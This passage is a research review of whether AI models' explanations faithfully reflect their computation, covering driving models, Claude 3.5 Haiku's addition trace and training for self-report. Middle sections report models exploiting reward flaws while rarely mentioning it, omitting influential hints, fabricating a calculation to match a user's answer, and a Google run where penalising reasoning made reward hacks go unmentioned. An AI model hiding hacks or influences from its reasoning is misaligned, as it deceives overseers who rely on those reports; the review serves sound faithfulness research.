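AutoVLA's text also matched its path in 66 of 74 scenes on PhysicalAI-AV. The text describes the path well even though the path barely depends on the text's content. Alpamayo-1.5's path depends more on the content of its text, but that text describes the path no better than chance.

AutoVLA's text and path probably match because both can draw on the same camera images and driving instruction. Replacing the stated decision with a different one hardly changes the path. Similarly, a passenger who reads the same satnav as the driver can announce every turn correctly even if the driver never listens. An accurate description of what a car will do is therefore poor evidence that the description helped produce the action, and no evidence about why the car does it.

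The test behind Alpamayo's seemingly damning results is coarse, because it only checks whether the endpoint lies to the left or right of the car's starting position and heading. On a road that bends right, a car can nudge left around a parked van, as stated, and still finish to the right. A nudge is also temporary by NVIDIA's definition, so the car may have returned to the middle of its lane before the path ends. AutoVLA's endpoints are about seven metres apart, which suggests that its "left" and "right" mostly refer to turns or lane changes, and these are much easier to detect.

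The consistency reward instead compares the sentence with a sequence of small steering actions, so a model could satisfy it with a brief movement to the left and still fail the endpoint test. Measuring the car's distance from the centre of its lane throughout the manoeuvre would be fairer. Some of the mismatches are real, though. Manalu and colleagues found cases by inspection, and dedarrow described a car that hit things after curving the wrong way.

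### Removal of the named object

Changing the scene instead of the text comes closest to measuring what caused a model's action. If a model explains that it is moving right for a stopped truck, researchers can erase the truck from the images and run the model again. Manalu and colleagues did this on PhysicalAI-AV for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. They compared three image-editing tools, chose the one whose results people rated as most realistic, and discarded edits that left traces, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights.

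The models' new explanations never treated the missing object as still there. This is encouraging because it shows that the text responds to the images. But the path did not always change with the explanation. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck gone, its explanation described a nudge to the left for a different vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

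That case suggests that the truck did not cause the original path, or at least was not needed for it. An onlooker would also stop mentioning a truck that was no longer visible, so the new text alone cannot show whether the old explanation was faithful. The rate at which the path changed when the named cause disappeared would be more informative, but Manalu and colleagues describe these results from inspection and do not report it. Their method also starts from objects that the model named, so it would miss an influence that the model never mentions.

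### A conflicting result from one scene

Chembu and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion about Alpamayo-1.5, that its reasoning is functionally decorative. They took a scene in which a car accelerates straight through a green light and replaced the model's reasoning with five incompatible texts. One warned of a pedestrian, and the others called for emergency braking at a red light, faster driving, a left turn and a right turn. The five resulting paths stayed close together, even when the researchers hid the camera images and the car's recent motion.

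When Chembu and colleagues removed the reasoning but kept the other inputs, Alpamayo-1.5's path was essentially unchanged. Manalu and colleagues found the same when they deleted the text. The two studies disagree, however, about whether a contradictory text changes the path.

The larger study is better evidence on that point. It ran each of 349 events three times and measured the shifts in metres. Chembu and colleagues compared plotted curves from a single scene, and a half-metre shift would be easy to miss in those plots. Their scene also came from nuScenes, whose frames are half a second apart, but NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-1.5 mostly on frames a tenth of a second apart and tested it only on those. The scene also showed a green light on an open road, where the planner has little need for text.

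It is harder to explain why the inserted text had no effect when the other inputs were hidden. Text may stop affecting the planner when its input is so unusual, or the inserted text may never have reached it. Manalu and colleagues can rule out the second possibility for their method, because their edits did move the path. One scene shows that Alpamayo-1.5 can plan without using its stated reasoning, but not that it always does.

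Most of *CausalDriveBench* tests whether models understand causes in traffic, not whether they report their own reasons accurately. A model could do well at one and badly at the other. Across 13 models, accuracy on 7,285 questions about causes was almost unrelated to error in predicting paths. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% of the questions correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing.

### The reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis

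After training several versions of the same models on about 50,000 recorded driving samples, Song and colleagues proposed the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, the hypothesis that driving models plan without using their stated reasoning. GPT-4.1 wrote the labels, using the scene and the human driver's future path to explain the logic behind that path.

Some versions learned to write this reasoning before the path, and others learned to output only the path. The researchers also withheld the images from some versions and the text inputs describing the car's speed, recent motion and route from others. Leaving out the reasoning made little difference to planning quality, but leaving out the text inputs made it much worse. A version with neither images nor reasoning matched or beat the full model. Song and colleagues infer that the reasoning is a by-product of training and that the path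 comes mainly from shortcuts, such as continuing the car's recent motion.

The experiment shows that these models didn't need to learn reasoning to plan well. It is weaker evidence about whether a model that has learned to reason uses that reasoning, because the model could rely on it even if another model plans equally well without it. Manalu and colleagues make this objection, which is why they edited the text within a single trained model. Their results support the hypothesis for ORION and largely for AutoVLA, but Alpamayo-1.5's response to contradictory text counts against the strongest version of it.

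Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which did not substantially restore the link. This is not surprising, because they rewarded accurate position, accurate speed and the right output format, none of which required the reasoning to match the path.

Text can also influence a model's decision without identifying what the decision should depend on. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained models on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing and keeping speed. Some versions first wrote a passage about how the accident could have been avoided. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this raised accuracy from 21.7% to 45.7% when the right answer was to stop, but lowered it from 59.3% to 45.1% when the right answer was to keep speed. The passage made the model more cautious in general. Hiding the object that caused an accident changed the models'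 decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant one, whereas people changed their decisions only when the real cause was hidden.

### Effects of the labels and effects of the architecture

None of these studies varied who wrote the labels, so they cannot show that observers' guesses caused the weak connection between text and path. The models' architecture could explain it more simply. Alpamayo's planner, like the one in *XCoT-VLA*, receives camera data and the car's recent motion as well as the stated reasoning, so it could have learned to do without the reasoning even if every driver in the dataset had explained their own reasons perfectly. ORION's planner receives an internal summary instead of the written words, and OmniDrive's doesn't receive the reasoning at all, which is why Manalu and colleagues excluded that model.

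Training matters too, but its effect is hard to isolate. Manalu and colleagues describe the two Alpamayo models as differing only in reinforcement learning, but according to NVIDIA, Alpamayo-1.5 is also built on a newer language model, Cosmos-Reason2, and can follow navigation guidance and answer questions. The consistency reward may well have strengthened the connection between stated reasons and driving, but these other differences could also explain why Alpamayo-1.5 is more sensitive to meaning.

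The same reward could have affected the final path less than the text. In the design that *Alpamayo-R1* describes, the language model learns to write the path as a series of tokens, and reinforcement learning appears to act on those tokens. In use, a separate component generates the path, and training that component does not update the language model. If Alpamayo-1.5 follows the same design, its sentences may agree better with the path written in tokens, which the car does not drive.

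Chembu and colleagues suspect that the consistency reward also did harm. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points lower on their causal questions than the general-purpose model it was built from, and they suggest that the reward ties its reasoning to typical paths. This remains a hypothesis because it is based on three models with different rewards, none of which they retrained.

The labels should matter most for the cause that a sentence names. Researchers could isolate this effect by shuffling the stated causes among clips that show the same manoeuvre and training a second copy of the model on the shuffled labels. The decisions in the labels would stay accurate, but the causes would be nearly random. If the second copy drove as well as the first, and its path responded in the same way to edits and removed objects, the causes in the original labels would have contributed little to the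 first copy's driving.

NVIDIA intends the Alpamayo models mainly as teachers for smaller models that run in cars. Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights NVIDIA released in August 2026, can also write Chain of Causation labels for a developer's own recordings. A small model trained on those labels would learn to explain itself from the guesses of a network that had learned from observers' guesses. Neither Manalu and colleagues nor Chembu and colleagues tested Alpamayo 2 Super.

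## Where a language model's explanations of itself come from

When asked how it reached an answer, a chatbot such as Claude or Gemini can also give a fluent first-person account, although it didn't learn to do so from any single set of labels. Nobody knows exactly which parts of training produce these accounts, but developers have documented the main stages.

### Three routes for outsiders' reasons

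People wrote most of the text that a language model first learns from, and much of it explains how or why people do things. Novelists explain why characters leave home, teachers explain how to add, and forum users explain why they sold their cars. A model that learns to predict such text must become good at writing the reason a person would give. It may use the same skill when someone asks about its own behaviour. This is only an inference, but a reasonable one, since the text can hardly describe the workings of a network that did not exist when people wrote it.

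Developers then train the model on written demonstrations of good replies. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists pairs of instructions and responses, along with a curated set of solutions to mathematics problems. Someone who writes such a solution knows one way to solve the problem, but not how the network will solve it. The card documents that the demonstrations exist, but how far they shape a chatbot's account of itself is again an inference, because a worked solution explains the problem without describing the solver.

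Ratings also influence a model's explanations. A person or a judge model compares replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Google's card documents this practice too, listing human preference data. A rater normally sees the question *x*, the answer *a* and the explanation *r*, but not the cause *z* inside the network. The reward is then some function R(x, a, r) which, like the cross-entropy loss, does not take *z* into account. For a given question and answer, the same explanation gets the highest reward whatever *z* was.

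There is less direct evidence that chatbot raters prefer explanations that sound right to accurate ones. The crowd workers in Hase and colleagues' study gave high ratings mainly to explanations that revealed the answer, and the judge model for Alpamayo compared Alpamayo's reasoning with an observer's label. The first result comes from small models and the second from a driving model, so applying either to chatbots requires a further inference.

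However, the open model Olmo 3 has public checkpoints from each stage of its later training, and Mayne and colleagues, who scored explanations from Olmo 3 checkpoints, found signs that faithfulness increases over these stages. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) describes the stages as demonstrations, then preferences from a judge model, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If demonstrations and ratings simply replaced accurate reports with plausible ones, faithfulness should have gone down.

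### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because everyone knows how people are taught to do it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the year before, works out 36 + 59. They looked for *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 9. They found two pathways that run side by side:

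- One estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers of roughly the right size combine to activate a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- The other works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a kind of memorised table entry, which activates "the sum ends in 5".

The two results together are enough to give the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The method works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, and no step in it resembles carrying a 1.

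The researchers then asked the model to explain briefly how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. The researchers traced the answer again within this longer conversation and found the same pathways as before.

A teacher who saw only "36 + 59 = 95" would probably write the same explanation, no matter who had done the sum. The explanation is a good argument that 95 is right. The question may also have prompted this explanation, since "how did you get that?" can be a request for a method the listener could follow. But it is wrong as an account of how the model did the sum, except for the step in which 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5.

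The researchers think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process that gave it no insight into its own method. They traced how the model computes the sum but not where its explanation came from, so their account of the explanation's origin is an inference. One could test it by training a small model on text in which people explain addition in an unusual way, such as working from left to right, and checking whether its explanations change while its internal pathways stay the same.

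### What the addition finding rests on

The researchers could not read the pathways directly from Haiku, so they trained a second network, built from more interpretable features, to reproduce Haiku's internal activity. They then traced how the second network's features influenced one another. The largest version of this network built for Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%, and when the researchers disturbed it and Haiku in the same way, their responses diverged over successive layers. The traces are therefore hypotheses about Haiku that need a separate check.

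In one such check, the model had to predict a journal's year of publication in a citation. The volume number ended in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ended in 9, so the same table entry was active. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the entry supplies the last digit. They also mapped which of 10,000 sums activated the features. There is good evidence that these pathways exist, but weaker evidence that no carrying happens anywhere, because the copy could have missed it.

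The self-report, however, comes from a single exchange. It shows that a model can give a false account of a calculation it got right, but not how often this happens.

Other models add in different ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and they propose that the models add by rotating it, much like adding hours on a clock face. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for separate digit positions, which is closer to the schoolbook method. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) also finds an orderly procedure in a Llama model but doesn't equate it to the human one.

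Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models decide whether to carry by looking only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, for example, a model that writes the hundreds digit first adds 1 + 2 and looks ahead to 4 + 5, which makes 9. Whether there is a carry depends on the units, which are beyond that one digit, so the model has to guess. The heuristic works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails when there are more. Someone who believed a model's explanation of how it carries would not expect that failure.

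In experiments on Olmo-3, Dalton trained *probes*, which are simple classifiers that try to read a value from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered the carries accurately, so this model does contain the information that the schoolbook explanation mentions. But when Dalton altered the internal activity to flip a carry, the answer rarely changed to match. On 64 pairs of problems, one method produced the expected answer 12.5% of the time in the fully trained model and 1.6% in the version trained only on demonstrations. A cruder method, tested on another 64 pairs, never produced it. The carries may be stored in a form these methods could not alter, or the model may not use what the probes detected. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, likewise urge caution about drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

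### Working that the model writes down first

Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have helped to produce the answer. A model that writes out its working first can read it back and could use it to reach the answer. Dalton tested this by blocking Olmo-3's attention to individual steps in its written reasoning and measuring how much its later predictions changed. In the fully trained model, blocking statements about carries changed the predictions more than blocking matched random statements.

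The fully trained version's written reasoning also helped the other versions of the model. Dalton gave all three versions the same written reasoning and asked for the final answer. Each was more accurate with reasoning from the fully trained version than with reasoning from the two earlier ones, so whatever made that reasoning useful was in the text.

This suggests one way a borrowed explanation can become true. A model may have learned the words "carry the 1" by imitating people, but if it writes them before the answer and then relies on them, carrying is part of how it reached the answer. But relying on the text does not guarantee that the text is good. The version trained on judge preferences was similarly sensitive to statements about carries, but its accuracy did not improve as much.

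### Influences that models leave out

Written reasoning can still omit something that affected the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions in prompts designed to bias the models towards particular answers. In some prompts, the right answer to every worked example was option A. In others, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

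Models that reason at length before answering explain their answers more faithfully than other models do, but they still often leave out what influenced them. For *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When the hint led a model to change its answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The researchers also trained models in six settings where a flaw offered an easy reward. The models exploited the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

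Anthropic's tracing study gives an example of such an omission in a model's internal computation. A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and claimed to have worked out the answer as 4. Haiku cannot calculate that cosine directly. The trace showed that it divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Haiku's reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the trace matched the written steps, and a wrong suggestion did not change the result.

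When a model's explanation leaves out a hint that influenced its answer, the model could have no access to that influence, or training could have taught it not to mention such things. How often models mention hints isn't enough to tell which is true. People who explain an exam answer seldom write that they copied it, so training on human-written text would encourage the omission in either case.

These rates are also out of date, and they are getting harder to replace. Mayne and colleagues point out that the tests only work on models that are swayed by the cue, and that newer models are swayed less and less. They quote Anthropic's document on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company reported having no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". If a model ignores the cues, researchers can't check whether it admits to using them, so a low number of failures would be little evidence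 of its honesty on other matters.

### Google's penalty for shortcuts

A more recent result comes from training instead of prompting. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for *reward hacking* (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

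If the signs of hacking are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the model would have mentioned 89 and not mentioned 11. By the end there would be 126 hacks, of which it would mention 80 and not mention 46. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. The 61% drop is much larger, presumably because it counts words and the model had come to discuss its hacks more briefly or in different words.

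In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison makes the result convincing because it suggests that pressure on the reasoning text caused the model to stop mentioning hacking.

This is the best documented case of the route through ratings, although it involves a penalty on reasoning rather than a reward for a chatbot's explanations. Anthropic's researchers studied a deliberate version, in which developers trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the reward system and penalised it for mentioning them. The model did not disclose the biases when asked, but an internal feature for them was active in all 100 test conversations. Suppressing such features made some of the biased behaviour much rarer.

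At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, a far higher rate than in the 2025 experiment, though the rates are not directly comparable because the tasks and definitions differ. One plausible reason for the gap is that a model can use a simple hint without mentioning it, but a hack that takes several steps to plan is hard to carry out without writing some of the plan down.

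### Explanations that help predict behaviour

The main evidence for taking models' explanations seriously is the simulatability study by Mayne and colleagues. They measured what share of a predictor's possible improvement an explanation delivers. They used real records on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing, plus a set of moral dilemmas, rather than inserting odd words or hints. They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of the seven datasets. Paired records differed in at most two features, so if a model changed its answer, the cause had to be one or both of those features, or chance.

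On average, the explanations from each of the 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points depending on the model. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. The results held with other predictors and prompts, and when the models' reasoning replaced their explanations to users.

A perfect score was impossible because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest achievable score as 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The models scored 35.6% and 34.9%, so most of the shortfall is not due to this variation.

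Scores also varied with the subject, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. In the income records, explanations were most misleading when the two cases differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age did not affect the rate of misleading explanations. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the relevant facts, and are not hiding a bias.

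The table compares models' own explanations with outsiders' for each model family. The outside explanations all came from models that belonged to other families and had given the same answer. The last column divides the second score by the first.

| Model family | Own explanation | Explanation from another family | Share of the benefit that outsiders provide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
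| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Mayne and colleagues infer privileged access because the models' advantage exceeds the margin of error in all five families. But outsiders' explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore came from general knowledge about how such cases are decided, which another model could supply without seeing the first model's workings.

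### Shared habits or inner access

A model's access to its own processing is only one possible explanation for the remaining advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. A doctor can explain a colleague's diagnosis better if the two trained at the same hospital, because they learned to look for the same things. The similarity is even greater when a model explains its own diagnosis, because the same network produces both the diagnosis and the explanation. The model can process the patient's record again when it writes the explanation, and the same weights that made age affect the diagnosis will tend to make the explanation mention age. The explanation would then be better than an outsider's even if nothing in it came from the processing that produced the diagnosis.

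The comparison does not rule out shared habits as the reason the model's own explanations helped more, because the outside explanations came only from other model families. A useful control would be to show a fresh copy of the same model the question and the answer, and have it explain the answer as someone else's decision. If the copy's explanations helped just as much, shared habits would be enough to account for the advantage.

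The outsiders also had a disadvantage that an observer need not have. They were explaining their own answers, which happened to match the model's, and had not studied the model whose behaviour the predictor was trying to guess. In Morris and colleagues' experiments on choosing homes, observers saw all 100 of a person's choices. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models' explanations contain information that nobody could derive from the models' inputs and outputs, but showing this would require outsiders who had seen many of those inputs and outputs.

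Written text could also account for some of the advantage. Most of the families reason before they answer, and a model that can reread its reasoning has information that an outsider lacks. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge this and point to Gemma 3, which does not reason in this way but still did better with its own explanations, though its advantage was the smallest of the five. They also randomized whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first. An explanation that comes first can shape the answer, as Olmo-3's written carries did, and it would then be informative for that reason and not because the model had introspected.

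Models may still have privileged access. The advantage is small but consistent, and it would be surprising if a network's explanations were completely cut off from the processing alongside them. To separate access from habit, researchers need to change the cause of a model's behaviour in a way that its habits would not reveal, which they can do by fine-tuning models to describe themselves.

### When a borrowed theory fits the model

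A theory of behaviour that a model has learned from people will correctly describe the model's behaviour when the model and people rely on the same evidence. This is likely in tasks where people produced the answers that the model learned from and the useful cues are obvious. For example, people would take the word "dreadful" in a film review as a sign that the review is probably negative, and a model that classifies reviews well has probably learned to use the word too.

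Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, found a pattern of this kind in DeepSeek-R1, which classified film reviews, news articles and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies. Patil trained simple classifiers on the same tasks to identify the words that counted for or against each label. DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned more of the words that supported the label when the model was right, and more of the words against it when the model was wrong.

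A competent onlooker's explanations would show the same pattern, so, as Patil accepts, it is not evidence of access. The second half of the result is close to automatic, because Patil sorted the words by the simple classifier's label. If the classifier was right and DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, the "contradicting" words were often just the ones that favoured DeepSeek-R1's answer. The supporting words were good reasons for the label, but DeepSeek-R1 could usually get the label right without them. Its accuracy on news articles was 84.8% with those words removed, compared with 85.4% with random words removed.

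Borrowed theories are poor explanations when the cause is something people would not think of or would not admit to, such as the position of the right answer in a list of examples. Nisbett and Bellows found this pattern in people's reports about the job applicant. The wide gap between diabetes and moral dilemmas in Mayne and colleagues' results may have a similar source. Medical writing explains which signs suggest diabetes, and a model can use and cite those signs, but the principles people cite in moral dilemmas are a poorer guide to whom a model will spare.

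These explanations also fail when a network has found its own way to do something that people do differently, and a correct answer doesn't show that the explanation is true. Haiku got a sum right but falsely said that it had carried the 1. If the user had asked it to write out the columns first, and its answer had then depended on the written 1, the same explanation could have been true.

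## Experiments that train models on measured causes of their own behaviour

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a list of 14 television shows and asked for a short story about two of them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 replies.

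Like the shoppers who chose stockings, the model gave a sensible reason and didn't mention the effect of position. But researchers can repeat this kind of experiment thousands of times on one model and use the results as training labels. The loss function can stay the same, because these labels vary with the causes of the model's own behaviour.

### Randomly chosen preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) made the causes easy to identify by instilling them. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on the choices of 100 imaginary agents. Each agent chose between two options of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. An agent's options always differed in the same five attributes, such as a condo's size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each agent a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and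 the agent chose the option with the higher weighted total. Macbeth was therefore as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training data included 50 choices by each agent but not the weights.

The researchers then had the models make 5,000 new choices and used those choices to estimate the models' weights. These measured weights correlated 0.84 (GPT-4o) and 0.87 (GPT-4o-mini) with the intended ones, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to consider a choice on an agent's behalf but report only how heavily they weighted each attribute.

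The researchers then fine-tuned the models a second time, on correct reports for half of the agents. They tested the models on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. Finally, they tested the models on 100 new agents, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. No training had covered these agents, so the models had to rely on their existing assumptions about what each one would like, which Plunkett and colleagues call native weights.

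| Correlation of reported with measured weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instilled weights, reports by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Instilled weights, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled weights, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

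The models could not have read the instilled weights from the prompt, which contained only the two options. Nor could they have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they made none in the conversations where they gave reports. They also could not have guessed the weights by common sense, because the weights were random, as the first row confirms. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls this the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature. After training on reports, the models came close to the correlation of about 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people.

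The results on native weights matter most, because developers would mainly want reports about preferences they did not instil, but these results are also less well controlled. Native preferences probably follow common sense, so an outsider might guess them too. Plunkett and colleagues did not check this by asking one model to report another's weights.

Part of what the models learned may also have been how to use the scale. They had to rate how heavily they weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100. A model that tended to choose quieter options could reasonably answer 80 for noise level, meaning that noise matters a lot, when the measured weight is negative. About half the weights in the training examples were negative, so the examples would have taught the models that a negative number means an attribute counts against an option, in addition to anything they taught about self-description.

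Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Training on Macbeth's choices may have taught the models two separate habits, choosing low ceilings for Macbeth and describing him as someone who likes them. The reports would then be accurate without drawing on the process that makes the choices.

### Descriptions of internal activity

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took their labels from existing models instead of instilling anything. An *explainer* model learns to answer questions about a *target* model, with this loss:

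loss = −E[log p(T(M, q) | q)]

Here M is the target, q is a question about it, T is the procedure that finds the answer, and p is the probability the explainer gives to that answer. The explainer can be a copy of the target or a different model trained on the same labels. If the copy does better, this supports what Li and colleagues call the *privileged access hypothesis*, that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than a different model trained to explain them. Barez and colleagues list this hypothesis among the core hypotheses of research on the inner workings of networks.

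One set of questions was about what a feature of Llama-3.1-8B responds to. The researchers inserted the feature, a long list of numbers, into the explainer's input in place of a word, and trained the explainer to output a description such as "city names". They tested it on new features and on full activations, which combine everything the target model represents at one word.

| Explainer | New features | Full activations |
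| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| The target, without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The first score is a judge model's rating of how closely the description matches an existing one. The second measures how well the description predicts where the activity occurs. Both are out of 100.

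The target did much better than Qwen3-8B, especially on full activations, but Llama-3-8B, a separate model with the same architecture and very similar training, did about as well. Llama-3-8B's internal activity was 97% similar to the target's by one measure, compared with 0.1% for Qwen3-8B. When Li and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B as the target, the instruction-tuned version described Gemma-2-9B's features better than Gemma-2-9B itself did (57.1 against 43.5).

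The explainer's similarity to the model it explains therefore seems to matter more than whether the two are the same model. The task also requires little resembling introspection, because the researchers give the explainer the activity it has to describe. A closely related model represents things in much the same way, so it can interpret that activity too.

Language models wrote the labels for this task after looking at texts that activate each feature, so the labels are observers' summaries of when a feature is active, not measurements of its effect on the output. Li and colleagues examined 100 of the explainer's descriptions that received the lowest score. They attributed about 44% of the failures to poor labels and only about 27% to clear mistakes by the explainer. One label described a feature as responding to technical terms about computing, but the explainer correctly described it as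 responding to contrasts such as "rather than".

### Predictions of measured effects

Li and colleagues' other two tasks did use measured causes. In *activation patching*, they ran the target on a phrase such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed from France to Italy. In *input ablation*, they gave the target a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "The answer is B", then removed the hint and checked the answer again. The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be.

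| Target | Explainer | Patching, fully correct | Hint removal, fully correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Itself, trained | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 41.7% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Itself, untrained | 3.2% | 8.1% |

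Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so the result isn't only due to one model being better at explaining. The untrained models did very poorly on both tasks, which suggests that without training, models' reports don't reflect whatever access they have.

Surprisingly little of the patching advantage comes from the inserted activity. When the researchers withheld this activity from the Qwen explainer, the explainer's score fell only to 59.9%, still higher than Llama's score with it. Qwen probably relied mostly on general knowledge of how it responds to such texts.

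An even simpler explanation for hint removal is that the explainer can see the question, answer it again while ignoring the hint, and give the result. Qwen could get Qwen's answer this way, but Llama would have to guess it. This *self-simulation* gives a model a real advantage over an outside observer, but it requires no record of how the model reached its first answer, and it works only when the model can easily run the alternative.

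### Disputes over privileged access

In the earlier paper *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same kind of data. The first model was more accurate, which they took as evidence of privileged access. As Plunkett and colleagues point out, the models predicted outputs and not the reasons for them, and Binder and colleagues acknowledged that self-simulation could be enough to explain the result.

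Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) also object, in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, that two models trained on different data may differ in ways that make one better at predicting itself, even without introspection. In their own study, they asked models about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to sentences. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

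Another dispute concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) describe a Gemini model that wrote a sentence and then correctly judged whether its temperature was high or low. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Siyuan Song and colleagues gave other models the same prompt and sentence and asked them to judge the temperature of the model that wrote it. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the models that had written the sentences were no more accurate than the other models, and their reports followed the style of the text instead of the actual setting. A model that infers a high temperature from its own wild writing is using evidence available to any reader.

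The models in these two negative studies had no training in describing themselves, so the results are compatible with the low scores that models got before training in Li and colleagues' experiments. Karvonen and colleagues pose a more serious challenge because they did train models on measured causes.

The researchers sampled 30 replies to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picked out unexpected behaviour and tried 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to see what produced it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 replies. After the investigating model renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30.

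Each experiment became a yes-or-no question about whether an edit would change the behaviour. The answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was 15 points or less. Training on tens of thousands of these questions made models much better at predicting their own behaviour, including on prompts from a different source. But they did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that simply read the conversation.

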